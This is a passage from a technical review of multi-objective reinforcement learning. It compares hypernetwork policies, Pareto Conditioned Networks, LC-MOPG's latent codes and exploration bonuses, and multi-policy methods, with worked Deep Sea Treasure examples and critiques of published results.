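Liu and colleagues also prove that PSL-MORL has a higher Rademacher complexity than PD-MORL, which takes the weights as an ordinary input. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. A higher value means the network can represent more varied policies, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find good ones. The version without shared parameters did poorly even though it also produced a separate policy for each weighting.

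### Gains over a plain extra input

Madabushi, Janwani and Tucker (2026) make the most direct comparison in *MOCHA*, a system that designs a robot's body and controller together. Its hypernetwork takes the preference weights and six body dimensions, such as leg lengths, and outputs a policy for that body and trade-off. They also trained an ordinary network with the same inputs, number of parameters and PPO losses.

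After 3 billion training steps, the hypernetwork's hypervolume was 28% larger than the ordinary network's on Cheetah, a running robot. On a two-legged walker it was only slightly larger, at 2.72 million against 2.58 million. The ordinary network did about as well as the hypernetwork on Cheetah's height and energy objectives but didn't learn to run fast. Madabushi and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the walker result may be due to chance.

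The gain in speed was much larger. Training took about two hours with the hypernetwork and about six with the ordinary network. The hypernetwork runs only once per rollout, and the small policy it produces then chooses every action, whereas the ordinary network runs in full at every step. This advantage depends on keeping the preference weights fixed during a rollout, since each change requires a new policy.

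MOCHA builds on MORLAX, a hypernetwork version of PPO for thousands of parallel simulations. Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, who designed MORLAX (*MO-Playground*, 2026), found that using each of a few weight vectors in many simulations often worked better than giving every simulation its own vector. They attribute this to less noisy gradients. Some simulations always use the weight vectors that put all the weight on one objective, so that training covers the ends of the front.

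A hypernetwork can still collapse. When Madabushi and colleagues normalised advantages across all body designs, the policy learned nearly the same actions for every body. Normalising within each design fixed this. MOCHA sums weighted advantages early, so this is another case where scaling the advantages prevented collapse without late weighting.

### Why many weights still lead to the same corner

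On the half-cheetah, Hyper-MORL produced policies in one corner of the front for a large range of weight vectors, while two similar weight vectors elsewhere produced clearly different behaviour. Shu and colleagues tried 2,000 evenly spaced weight vectors and still did not get a continuous front. They explain that a weighted sum cannot find the flat or inward-curving parts of a front.

The hypernetwork changes how the policy depends on the weights, but training still looks for the highest weighted sum.

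In theory, randomised policies fill in any inward curves in the Pareto front, leaving only flat stretches as a problem. But Hyper-MORL's policies draw each action from a normal distribution around a single average, so they cannot easily switch at random between two different gaits. The front formed by the policies that the network can represent may therefore still curve inward.

Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that D3PO has the same limit. They tried several non-linear ways of combining objectives within PPO, but each either made training unstable or lost the benefit of being non-linear. One of these, a smooth maximum of the clipped objectives, resembles the smooth Tchebycheff score of Kubo and colleagues, but it uses advantages within a batch instead of shortfalls in total return. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence about whether PPO could optimise a true Tchebycheff score.

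## Policies conditioned on target returns or random codes

Training on a weighted sum misses every point on an inward-curving part of the front. Two other single-network designs avoid weighted sums. Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) take a desired return vector as input and learn to repeat past runs that achieved it. LC-MOPG, the latent-conditioned policy gradient of Kanazawa and Gupta, takes a random code as input and reinforces runs whose returns lie close to the best ones in the current batch. Both can learn deterministic policies that reach all ten treasures on the original Deep Sea Treasure map.

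### How PCN learns from its own runs

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* turns reinforcement learning into classification. The network takes the state, a desired return and a desired horizon, which is the number of steps in which to achieve that return. It outputs a score for each action.

The training data come from the agent's own runs. Once a run has ended, the agent can label each step with the return that followed it and the number of steps that were left. If the submarine collects the treasure worth 2 by the shortest route, the run gives three training examples:

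| Position | Return still to come | Steps left | Action to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, −3) | 3 | Right |
| One cell right | (2, −2) | 2 | Down |
| One cell right, one down | (2, −1) | 1 | Down |

The network learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. For one example this is

−log π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, Rₜ)

where Rₜ is the return still to come and hₜ the number of steps left. A poor run is valid data too, since it shows which actions lead to a poor return. The loss contains no weighted sum, so a point on an inward-curving stretch is no harder to request than any other.

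After training, a user might request (50, −14) in 14 steps. After each move, the agent subtracts the reward it received from the target and reduces the horizon by one step, so the next input is (50, −13) in 13 steps. This keeps the inputs in the same form as the training labels. The agent samples actions according to their scores during training, but always takes the highest-scoring action afterwards.

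On the original map, PCN's hypervolume averaged 22,845.4 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.2. These are exactly the figures we would get if four runs found the complete front and the fifth missed only the treasure worth 74. The paper's other score, the largest gap between the true front and the points found, is also consistent with this explanation.

### How PCN chooses its targets

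An agent that only repeats old runs cannot improve. PCN starts with runs of a random policy and then keeps requesting a little more than it has already achieved:

1. Pick a random undominated return from the stored runs, along with its horizon.
2. Pick one objective and compute its standard deviation σ over all the undominated returns.
3. Raise the target on that objective by a random amount between 0 and σ.
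4. Run the policy with this target and store the result. After a set number of runs, retrain the network.

If the target return is only slightly above those in the training data, the network will ideally generalise and choose similar actions, some of which may lead to a better return.

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* argues that raising an objective by at most σ keeps targets achievable, but this is false once the agent has found the true front. Raising one objective of a Pareto-optimal return gives an unattainable target, because a policy that met it would dominate that return. With all ten treasures in memory, σ is 38.6 for treasure, so PCN may set a target of up to 39.6 units of treasure in a single step. These targets do not corrupt the labels, because the agent labels each run with the return it achieved.

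The memory holds a limited number of runs. When choosing which to keep, PCN gives priority to runs whose returns lie close to an undominated return, and penalises those in crowded parts of the objective space. Without the penalty, many near-copies of a few easy compromises could fill the memory, and further training would reinforce them.

The paper credits PCN's stability to its fixed labels, since in a deterministic environment an action that once led to a certain return will do so again. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, nevertheless report instability. The labels stay correct, but each new undominated run changes which old runs look worth keeping, so the training data keep shifting. Their variant of PCN can score all stored runs by their distance to one shared reference point,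 such as the average of the undominated returns. By design, that variant favors trade-offs that treat the objectives fairly and neglects lopsided ones, so it does not solve the instability for someone who wants the whole front.

The memory also can't keep a run for every point on a very large front. Michailidis and colleagues cite a family of problems in which each additional two-way choice doubles the number of Pareto-optimal returns, so twenty choices produce more than a million.

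### Requests that no policy can meet

A user who knows little about the problem may request the best value on every objective. For the submarine this is (124, −1), the farthest treasure in one step. The training data contain nothing like this target, and the input becomes even less like the data as the run goes on. Each move costs 1 unit of time, so after two moves the remaining target is (124, 1), which has a positive time return that no run can produce. The network still outputs an action, but training gives no reason to expect a good one.

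*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) studied this failure with a single reward and a fixed set of recorded runs. The achieved return rose with the target up to about the best return in the data, but could fall sharply when the target was set higher. On a simulated walker, a plain network failed this way when most of the recorded runs were poor, but not when the data were better.

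A transformer, which processes the target and the state as separate items in a sequence, stayed reliable on all three of the walker's datasets. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it could ignore an unfamiliar target. To test this, they merged each target with the state so that the transformer could not ignore it, and its performance then also dropped at high targets. PCN multiplies its encodings of the target and the state element by element, so its performance probably drops at high targets too.

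One remedy is to train the network on target returns higher than any in the data. Nguyen and colleagues assign such targets to the best recorded runs and leave the actions unchanged, so the network learns to produce known good actions when the target is too high. They also give high-return runs more weight in training. Together, the two changes improved the plain network by 18% and the transformer by 8% on a set of robot tasks.

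With several objectives, it is easier to ask for too much by accident, because each part of a target can be achievable while the combination is not. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) therefore introduces a learned mapping from preference weights to suitable target returns, and policies that take both as input. Policies trained on expert runs followed targets within the range of the data closely, and also followed some beyond it. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that good data make conditioning more reliable.

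Rescaling the returns is another remedy. If 1 stands for the best value of each objective in the data, a request for (1, 1) still means (124, −1). *MODULI* (2024) reports that such simple scaling fails to match preferences with achievable returns, and proposes two alternatives. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) scale returns according to the preference weights and always request 1 on every objective. For a user who cares mostly about time, a treasure value of 1 should then stand for the amount of treasure that fast runs bring back, rather than for 124.

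### Random outcomes and missing rewards

PCN labels actions with the returns of single runs, which can lead it to choose poor actions when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 50 or enter a lottery that gives 100 with a 1% chance and otherwise nothing. In every recorded run with a return of 100, the agent entered the lottery, so an agent asked for 100 enters it too and gets an average return of 1. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists this tendency to "count on luck" among the known limits of return conditioning. Terekhov and Gulcehre consider PCN unsuited to random environments because of the way it stores runs.

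Mild randomness does less damage. Reymond and colleagues adapted PCN to continuous actions and applied it to Belgium's exit from its first COVID-19 lockdown. Each week the policy decided how far to restrict contacts at work, at school and in leisure time, to limit both hospitalisations and lost contacts. In a deterministic version of the epidemic model, the achieved returns fell short of the requested ones by 0.007 on average on a normalised scale, or about 1,059 extra hospitalisations. In a random version the shortfall was 0.024, or about 3,633. (The paper lists the two counts in the opposite order, which does not fit the shortfalls.) Reymond and colleagues explain that the possible next states in the random version are similar, so the policy can compensate when a week goes slightly worse than expected.

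A policy can meet its target return and still behave badly. Some policies in the study lifted restrictions before the epidemic had died out. Hospitalisations began to rise again at the end of the summer, but the simulation stopped there, so the total stayed low. Other policies reached similar returns without this flaw, so the target return alone was not enough to distinguish them.

PCN also needs its rewards after training, because it subtracts them from the target. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that this applies to any policy that depends on the rewards accumulated so far. The submarine's rewards are easy to measure, since it only has to count its steps and recognise a treasure. But a robot whose training rewards came from motion-capture equipment in a laboratory may be unable to measure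 them elsewhere.

A learned model can estimate the missing rewards, but it predicts averages. If a step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, the model predicts (2, 2), so the policy's input doesn't show which objective has fallen behind. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the model's estimates during training as well, so that the policy learns to act without the exact rewards.

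### LC-MOPG step by step

LC-MOPG needs neither target returns nor stored runs. Each training iteration works as follows:

1. Draw N random codes c₁, …, c_N, each a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. On Deep Sea Treasure, N is 400 and d is 3.
2. Run the policy once with each code, keeping the code fixed for the whole run, and record the return vector Gᵢ.
3. Normalise the returns so that the units of the objectives do not matter.
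4. Give each run a score fᵢ based on its distance to the undominated returns in the batch.
5. Compute a bonus bᵢ for runs with above-average scores, which is larger when a run's return is unlike the others.
6. Add the two and replace negative totals with zero: Fᵢ = max(fᵢ + βbᵢ, 0), where β sets the strength of the bonus.
7. Change the policy's parameters θ to increase Σᵢ Fᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, cᵢ).

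The last step is the ordinary policy-gradient update with Fᵢ in place of the return. If a run scores well, the update makes all its actions more probable under the code that produced it. The same network can still behave differently under other codes.

Normalisation can use the mean and standard deviation, the median and interquartile range, or the median and full range. Kanazawa and Gupta usually prefer the interquartile range because a few disastrous runs, such as a robot falling over, barely affect it. But if most runs end in almost the same place, the interquartile range is close to zero and dividing by it becomes unstable, so the full range is safer. They used the full range on Deep Sea Treasure.

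Like other policy-gradient methods, LC-MOPG needs a lot of fresh experience. On Minecart, the ore-collecting task, training took 3,000 iterations of 400 runs each, or 1.2 million runs per network.

### The score and the jump it avoids

Let P be the set of undominated normalised returns in the batch, and Mⱼ the highest value of objective j in P. For a run with normalised return Ĝᵢ, the score is

Dᵢ = min( min over z in P of ‖z − Ĝᵢ‖, M₁ − Ĝᵢ₁, …, Mₘ − Ĝᵢₘ )

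fᵢ = (average of all D) − Dᵢ

The average can be the mean or the median. Suppose a batch has four submarine runs with returns (1, −1), (50, −14), (124, −19) and (24, −15). The first three are undominated, so D is 0 for each. For the last, D is 0.219, its distance from (50, −14) after scaling each objective by its full range. Using the mean, the three undominated runs score 0.055 and the dominated one scores −0.164.

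The first term in Dᵢ is the plain distance to the undominated set. Kanazawa and Gupta give an example of why this distance alone is not enough. Suppose the returns fill a square from 0 to 100 on both objectives, and one run reaches (100, 100), which dominates all the others. A run at (0, 100) is 100 away from it, so by plain distance it gets one of the lowest scores. If its second value rises by just 0.0001, no run dominates it, its distance falls to 0 and it gets the highest score. Such jumps would make training erratic.

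The remaining terms remove the jump. The run at (0, 100) matches the best value on the second objective, so M₂ − Ĝᵢ₂ is 0 and the run gets the top score both before and after the tiny change.

The drawback of this smoothness is that a run now gets the top score whenever it matches the best value on any one objective, however poor it is on the rest. On Deep Sea Treasure, a run that takes 49 steps to reach the farthest treasure scores the same as a direct run of 19 steps. LC-MOPG still found the direct route in every training run. One reason may be that evaluation tries 400 codes and hypervolume counts only the best run to each treasure, so a few codes that lead straight there are enough.

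Replacing negative totals with zero means training ignores bad runs instead of making their actions less probable. The replacement was essential in Kanazawa and Gupta's test on a control problem. Without it, the updates grew without limit and the network's parameters soon stopped being valid numbers. This is probably because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so training can keep improving the objective by pushing the probability of a bad run's actions towards zero.

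### What the random code does

Before a code enters the network, a fixed formula expands each of its d numbers into K cosines:

cos(πc), cos(2πc), …, cos(Kπc)

The network processes the state and the cosines computed from the code c in separate layers, then multiplies the results. Expanding c into cosines makes it easier for nearby codes to give different behaviours. For example, when c changes from 0.50 to 0.55, the first cosine changes by only 0.16, but the tenth changes by 1.

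Kanazawa and Gupta recommend a code with one or two more dimensions than the front, which usually means two or three for a problem with two objectives. More dimensions let the network represent more behaviours but slow down training.

Users can't interpret the code. Kanazawa and Gupta call it a "mathematical steering wheel" for switching policies. The score depends only on the returns that a set of codes produces, not on which code produced which return, so a network that swapped the behaviours of c and 1 − c throughout would offer the same policies and get the same scores. The random starting parameters and training determine which code leads to which treasure, so a code from one trained network is useless in another. With a preference weight, by contrast, users can at least express what they want, such as 0.9 on speed.

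### Tests on linear-quadratic control

To compare LC-MOPG with a known front on a continuous problem, Kanazawa and Gupta used linear-quadratic control, a classic problem in control theory. The state s is a position, and each action a shifts it. With two objectives, the first reward at each step is

r₁ = −(0.9s₁² + 0.1s₂²) − (0.1a₁² + 0.9a₂²)

and the second swaps the roles of the two coordinates. The first objective therefore mostly wants s₁ close to zero and little movement in the other coordinate. From the starting point (10, 10), the agent cannot do what is best for both. A standard equation gives the exact optimum for any weighted sum, and because this front bulges outward, weighted sums trace all of it.

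The table gives hypervolume as a share of the optimum, averaged over five training runs. The last column is for a variant with extra value networks.

| Problem | 1-dimensional code | 2-dimensional code | 3-dimensional code | With value networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives | 98.0% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 94.7% |
| Three objectives | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 89.0% |
| Two objectives, random disturbances | – | 96.5% | – | 91.7% |

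Kanazawa and Gupta's text gives 98.0% for two-dimensional codes on the two-objective problem, but their hypervolumes of 1.1457 and 1.1646 work out to 98.4%.

These results only weakly support the advice on code dimension. With two objectives, the differences are about as large as the spread between training runs. With three objectives, the front is a surface, yet a one-dimensional code did almost as well as a three-dimensional one. Kanazawa and Gupta suggest that the line of codes winds through the space of returns densely enough to cover the surface. The dimension may matter more on harder problems, since on a decision tree with 128 best solutions they had to tune it very carefully, along with the bonus and the network's width.

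LC-MOPG-V, the variant with value networks, is designed to give credit to individual actions. Two extra networks predict a run's score: Q(s, a) from a state and an action, and V(s) from the state alone. The update weights each action by Q(s, a) − V(s), so a good action in a poor run can still become more probable. Early learning was about twice as fast, but progress soon stalled. The points it found lay close to the true front but covered a narrower part of it.

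Kanazawa and Gupta suspect that faster learning leaves too little time for random exploration. Different learning rates and clipped scores did not solve the problem. Another possible cause is that neither value network takes the code as input. In the submarine's starting cell, moving down suits one code and moving right suits another, but Q gives each move a single value for all codes. The move with the higher value then becomes more probable under every code, which tends to reduce diversity.

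### Finding the code for a wanted trade-off

A user of LC-MOPG has to search for a code that produces the returns they want. The simplest way is to draw many codes, run the policy with each, and keep a table of the undominated returns and their codes. The user then picks a row and feeds its code to the network. The user from the earlier example, who needs at least 16 units of treasure within 13 steps, can pick the row for (16, −9) or (24, −13).

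*Pareto Conditioned Networks* criticises an older evolutionary method for the same need to run a policy before knowing its return. Searching for good codes this way is wasteful on Minecart. Kanazawa and Gupta made 10,000 runs with random codes, using the networks from five training runs. In 8,236 of the 10,000, the cart did not return home within the 1,000-step limit, and only 247 (about 2.5%) were on the front the method had found. If those 247 were spread evenly over the front's roughly 21 points, a user would need about 2,500 runs for a 95% chance of finding a particular point. The search also missed at least one compromise, a load of 0.6 units of one ore and 0.4 of the other, although it found the load with those amounts swapped.

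Random outcomes multiply the number of test episodes needed, because a single run is not enough to measure a policy's average return. In the control problem with disturbances, the repeated tests took 300,000 episodes. However, the user runs these tests only once per trained network, and the resulting table lists measured returns. A PCN user can skip the search by requesting one of the returns in memory, but has to run the policy to check how closely it meets the request.

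## How exploration bonuses get a policy out of local optima

A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists further away. An agent that learns a set of policies can get stuck in a local optimum even when every policy in the set is Pareto-optimal. For example, every random code given to an LC-MOPG network might lead to one of the two nearest treasures. Both are on the true front, so the set's only flaw is that it misses the other eight treasures.

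### Why the two nearest treasures are a trap

LC-MOPG scores each rollout (one run under one code) by its distance to the undominated returns in the same batch. No return can dominate (1, −1) or (2, −3), so rollouts that reach them always get the top score. A rollout that finds a deeper treasure gets the same score, so the scoring doesn't favour diving deeper.

A uniformly random policy finds shallow treasures more often than deep ones. In the starting cell, moving up or left only hits the edge, so the policy is equally likely to leave the cell downwards or to the right. The nearest treasure is directly below, so at least half the runs end there. The policy takes one of the 2,660 shortest routes to the farthest treasure about once in 100 million runs. It is more likely to get there by a slower route, but Kanazawa and Gupta trained on this problem for only 30 iterations of 400 runs, or 12,000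 runs. Each update also makes the actions in top-scoring runs more probable, so common outcomes become more common and the policy loses the randomness it needs to find the others.

Whether an agent gets stuck in a local optimum depends on the learner as well as the map. Yang and colleagues used envelope Q-learning to find all the good policies on the convex map in 2,000 runs, and described this as relatively easy. Their agent trains on many preference weights, and when the weights favour treasure, deeper treasures score strictly higher.

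### The nearest-neighbour bonus

The total that weights rollout i in LC-MOPG's update, max(fᵢ + βbᵢ, 0), includes a bonus bᵢ for a return unlike the others:

bᵢ = mᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance in normalised return space from rollout i to its k-th nearest other rollout. The mask mᵢ is 1 if the score fᵢ is above zero, meaning rollout i scored above the batch average, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a batch has eight rollouts: four reach the nearest treasure, two reach the second, one reaches the third, and one times out after 50 steps with nothing. Let k = 1 and β = 4. Max-min normalisation divides treasure by its range of 3 and time by its range of 49. The timeout falls short of the best value by a full range on both objectives, so its shortfall is 1. The other seven have a shortfall of 0, so the mean is 0.125.

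| Return | Rollouts | Score f | Distance d | Total without bonus | Total with bonus | Total with bonus but no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 4 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| (2, −3) | 2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| (3, −5) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.336 | 0.125 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| (0, −50) | 1 | −0.875 | 1.054 | 0 | 0 | 3.34 |

The bonus raises the (3, −5) rollout's share of the total weight in the update from one seventh to 66%. This makes the policy more likely to move right under that code, which also brings the next treasures within reach.

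The last column shows why the mask is necessary. The timeout is so bad that it is further from its neighbours than any other rollout. Without the mask, it would get the largest total, and the update would reinforce all 50 of its aimless moves.

Language models learning to solve mathematics problems have a similar difficulty. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) gave models a bonus for final answers they had rarely given before. This helped the models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers hurt generalisation. Versions that could also penalise frequently repeated answers did better.

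### How the settings change the bonus

The number k sets how many rollouts can share a return before it stops counting as unusual. On Deep Sea Treasure, Kanazawa and Gupta used k = 10 with 400 rollouts, so the bonus for a treasure disappears once eleven rollouts reach it. If the codes were spread evenly across the treasures, each treasure would have 40 rollouts and no bonus. If a treasure later became rare, its bonus would return, which helps prevent the network from forgetting it.

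Normalisation makes each rollout's bonus depend on the other rollouts in the batch. If a ninth rollout reached the farthest treasure at (124, −19), the treasure range would grow from 3 to 124. The bonus for the rollout at (3, −5) would then fall from 1.34 to 0.17, while the new rollout would get 4.07. A large discovery can therefore temporarily shrink the bonuses for small treasures.

The bonus can also reward wasted steps. Suppose instead that the ninth rollout reaches the third treasure after 15 steps, at (3, −15). It still gets the top score because it matches the best treasure value in the batch. Its return is 0.204 away from (3, −5), so both rollouts get the same total of 0.93, although one takes ten more steps.

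Centring the scores on the median instead of the mean can eliminate the bonus. In the eight-rollout batch, the median shortfall is 0, so no score is above zero. Under the published rule, no rollout would get a bonus, every total would be zero, and the policy would not change.

### Results with and without the bonus

Kanazawa and Gupta trained LC-MOPG with and without the bonus on both treasure maps. On the convex map, the version without it stayed at the two nearest treasures and never found the true front. With the bonus, all five training runs found the complete front. On the original map, training without the bonus could also fail.

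The same trap yields a very different share of the total hypervolume on the two maps. On the convex map, with the published discount factor and reference point, the two nearest treasures score 130.2 out of 241.73, or 54%. On the original map, with the reference point at (0, −200), they score 396 out of 22,855, or less than 2%.

The bonus was harder to use on the seven-level fruit tree, the decision tree whose 128 leaves are all Pareto-optimal. LC-MOPG needed very careful tuning there. With the final values, k = 10 and β = 10, it found every leaf in four of five runs.

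Part of the difficulty may be that the ordinary score gives no guidance there. Every leaf is undominated, so every rollout scores zero. The published mask would then block every bonus and training could not start, which suggests that the software does not block ties. If so, the bonus is the only signal. If the 400 rollouts were spread evenly, each leaf would get about three, so the tenth-nearest rollout would always be at a different leaf. The bonus would therefore keep favouring leaves with unusual returns even after the network had found every leaf. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the six-level tree has the same property and every run solved it.

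### New returns and new behaviour

The bonus can amplify a new return only after a rollout has reached it. If no rollout in the batch goes beyond the second treasure, there is nothing deeper to reinforce. Kanazawa and Gupta write that exploration depends entirely on the policy's randomness early in training, so they start with a nearly uniform policy. Their version with value networks stopped improving early, and they suggest that an entropy term might help by keeping the policy random for longer.

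The bonus also doesn't reward new behaviour that leads to a return already seen. A submarine that crosses most of the map and runs out of time just above the farthest treasure returns (0, −50), and so does one that spends all 50 steps bumping into the edge. Both get a total bonus of zero, although the first is much closer to a discovery.

Evolutionary algorithms have long had bonuses of both kinds. Like LC-MOPG, *SPEA2* (2001) uses the distance to a solution's neighbours in objective space to estimate how crowded its surroundings are. Novelty search measures distance between behaviours instead. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that an objective can misdirect a search, and replaces the objective with novelty alone. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), a policy's novelty is its average distance to the 25 nearest behaviours in the current population or an archive. The designer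 has to choose what counts as behaviour, such as the final position in a maze. LC-MOPG avoids this choice because it measures distance between returns, which it already has.

Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems*, add a behaviour bonus to NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm that spreads its solutions out in objective space. Their example is a team of rovers that earns the same reward whether most of its members sit idle or explore near other targets. For a run of N steps, the bonus is β times

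Ĥ = (1/N) Σₙ log εₙ

where εₙ is the distance from the team's joint position at step n to its k-th nearest joint position in the same run. Santos and colleagues add it to every objective, so teams that spread over more of the map get higher scores.

| Task | Runs per method | Hypervolume without bonus | Hypervolume with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better targets behind a wall | about 30 | 822 ± 165 | 973 ± 142 |
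| Early reward against total reward | 3 | 42.7 ± 3.3 | 63.3 ± 5.8 |

The ranges are standard errors. The 18% gain on the first task is smaller than the uncertainty, and the 48% gain on the second comes from only three runs per method. Santos and colleagues describe the second result as exploratory.

Their formula also compares positions within a single run rather than between policies, so 75 identical teams that all wander widely would all get a high bonus. Adding a policy's bonus equally to each of its objectives can change which policies dominate. With β = 0.05, a policy that is worse by 0.05 on both objectives would dominate the better one if its Ĥ were more than 1 higher. D3PO's diversity term compares policies, but only to make behaviour change with the preference weights.

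### Intrinsic rewards for single-objective agents

The usual exploration bonus in reinforcement learning is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself and adds to the task reward at each step:

total reward = r + βrᵢₙₜ

Common choices include:

- **Counts.** The reward falls as visits to a state accumulate, for example as 1/√N after N visits.
- **Prediction error.** The agent predicts the next observation, and the reward is the size of its mistake.
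- **Random network distillation (RND).** One network learns to copy the output of another that has fixed random parameters. The error is usually large in unfamiliar states and is used as the reward.

These rewards can guide an agent before it has received any task reward. A count bonus would reward a submarine for entering a new cell even if it found no treasure there, whereas LC-MOPG's bonus changes only when the return changes.

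However, novelty may have nothing to do with the task. In the noisy-TV problem, an agent finds a screen showing random static and keeps watching because it can never predict the next image. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that an RND agent spent two to four times as long in a room with such a screen as a goal-directed agent. The RND agent's success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent.

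*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) instead rewards learning progress, the fall in prediction error after the model updates. A model makes no lasting progress on static. But a single noisy observation can look like progress by chance, so the method trains a second network to estimate the previous model's average error. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) gives evidence that this matters. In an environment with unpredictable cells, an agent rewarded for one-step falls in error finished with an average error of 2.94, worse than the 2.35 reached by random exploration.

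Random rewards would raise LC-MOPG's bonus, but a noisy screen would not unless it affected the return. If a cell gave a random amount of treasure, a lucky rollout could have both a top score and an unusual return, so the update would reinforce its actions even if their average return were poor.

### Bias in the final policy

An intrinsic reward changes the agent's objective, so the best policy for the total reward may not be the best one for the task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small map with a goal at the top and objects along a bottom corridor. The objects moved to random places between runs, so they stayed novel. They drew the RND agent to the corridor, and it earned less task reward than an agent without a bonus.

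Across 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that RND would beat PPO at 0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.52. RND helped greatly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, but hurt on *James Bond*. No single bonus weight worked on every game they examined. Their own method trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus the bonus. When the second policy earns less task reward than the first, the method gives the task reward more weight. This raised the probability of beating PPO to 0.65.

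*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) treats exploration as a separate objective. The agent learns one value function, Q, for the task and another, U, for exploration, and chooses actions by Q + κU. Setting κ to zero stops exploration immediately. With an ordinary bonus, however, the value function still contains old exploration rewards after they no longer apply.

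Other corrections aim to leave the best policy unchanged. One subtracts the accumulated bonuses at the end of a run, and another fades the bonus to zero during training. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that neither kind beat uncorrected RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but their own method did. It adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would change which action is best, although in practice it has to rely on learned value estimates.

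The bias in LC-MOPG harms the user less. Its bonus can favour a wasteful run during training, as in the example with ten wasted steps. But the user compares the policies by their measured returns, which exclude the bonus, and can discard dominated ones. The drawback is that some codes produce policies nobody wants.

### When maximising an intrinsic reward gathers less information

The policy that maximises an intrinsic reward can be a poor choice even if the only goal is to learn about the environment. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* with a machine whose alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off a display. Play keeps the display on, showing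 random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether the record from one can be used to simulate the record from another. By this measure, inspecting is strictly more informative than playing. An agent that inspected can simulate the display by tossing coins, so it has lost no information. An agent that played cannot reconstruct the answer inspection would have given, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later.

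Several intrinsic rewards nevertheless favour play. With one count-based reward, every optimal policy skips inspection when the agent adds up rewards over 64 or more steps. With rewards based on how surprising an observation is, every optimal policy skips inspection at every discount factor below 1. Empowerment, which rewards an agent's influence over its future observations, also favours play because the agent can still change the displayed digit.

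Rewards based on changes in belief do better here, but they can still favour learning less. In another example, an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn only three of them, one at a time. Two rewards that measure how far beliefs move give a higher total for learning three bits, because the three small movements add up to more than the single large one. Expected information gain is higher for learning all four. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration when there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each a positive probability.

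These results concern exact optima in small, specially built environments, so they do not show how often the problem arises in practice. They also leave out what an agent observes during training, before it reaches the optimum. A count bonus that produces a poor final policy may still have led the agent to the reward it needed to find.

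## Single networks compared with envelope learning and separate policies

The alternative to one network is a collection of separately trained policies. Multi-policy methods differ mainly in how they choose which policy to train next. Most published comparisons favour a single network, but many rely on copied scores, unequal training budgets or poorly performing baselines.

### How the multi-policy methods work

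PG-MORL, published in 2020, keeps a population of policies and improves it over many generations. Each policy trains with PPO on a weighted sum of the rewards. A prediction model then estimates how much each policy would improve under each candidate weighting, and the next generation trains the policy-weighting pairs with the largest predicted gain to the front. Zhao, Che and colleagues object in *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this selection trains some policies repeatedly while others stagnate.

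Pareto front tracking first trains one policy for each objective alone, without using a population of policies. Starting from each of these policies at the ends of the front, it moves along the front in small steps, first improving every objective except the one that policy was trained on, then improving all of them together. It saves the policy after each step. Finally, it finds the largest gaps in the front, trains a new policy towards each gap and tracks outwards from there.

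C-MORL (2025) trains a few policies on fixed weightings, then extends the front by raising one objective while keeping the others above set limits. A limit can pick out an unsupported point, which no weighted sum selects. For example, the most treasure a deterministic submarine can fetch within 14 steps is 50 units, and this point is unsupported. According to Ambadkar and colleagues, C-MORL enforces the limits with a Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the reward with an adjustable multiplier. They argue that this is a weighted sum whose weights change during training. For any fixed multiplier, the best deterministic policy does still go to the nearest or the farthest treasure. But as the multiplier changes, training can pass through policies that reach other treasures, and an algorithm that saves policies along the way can keep them.

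Generalised policy improvement reuses stored policies under new weights. Each stored policy i has a network Qᵢ that predicts return vectors, and for weights w the agent takes the action

argmax over a of max over i of w · Qᵢ(s, a)

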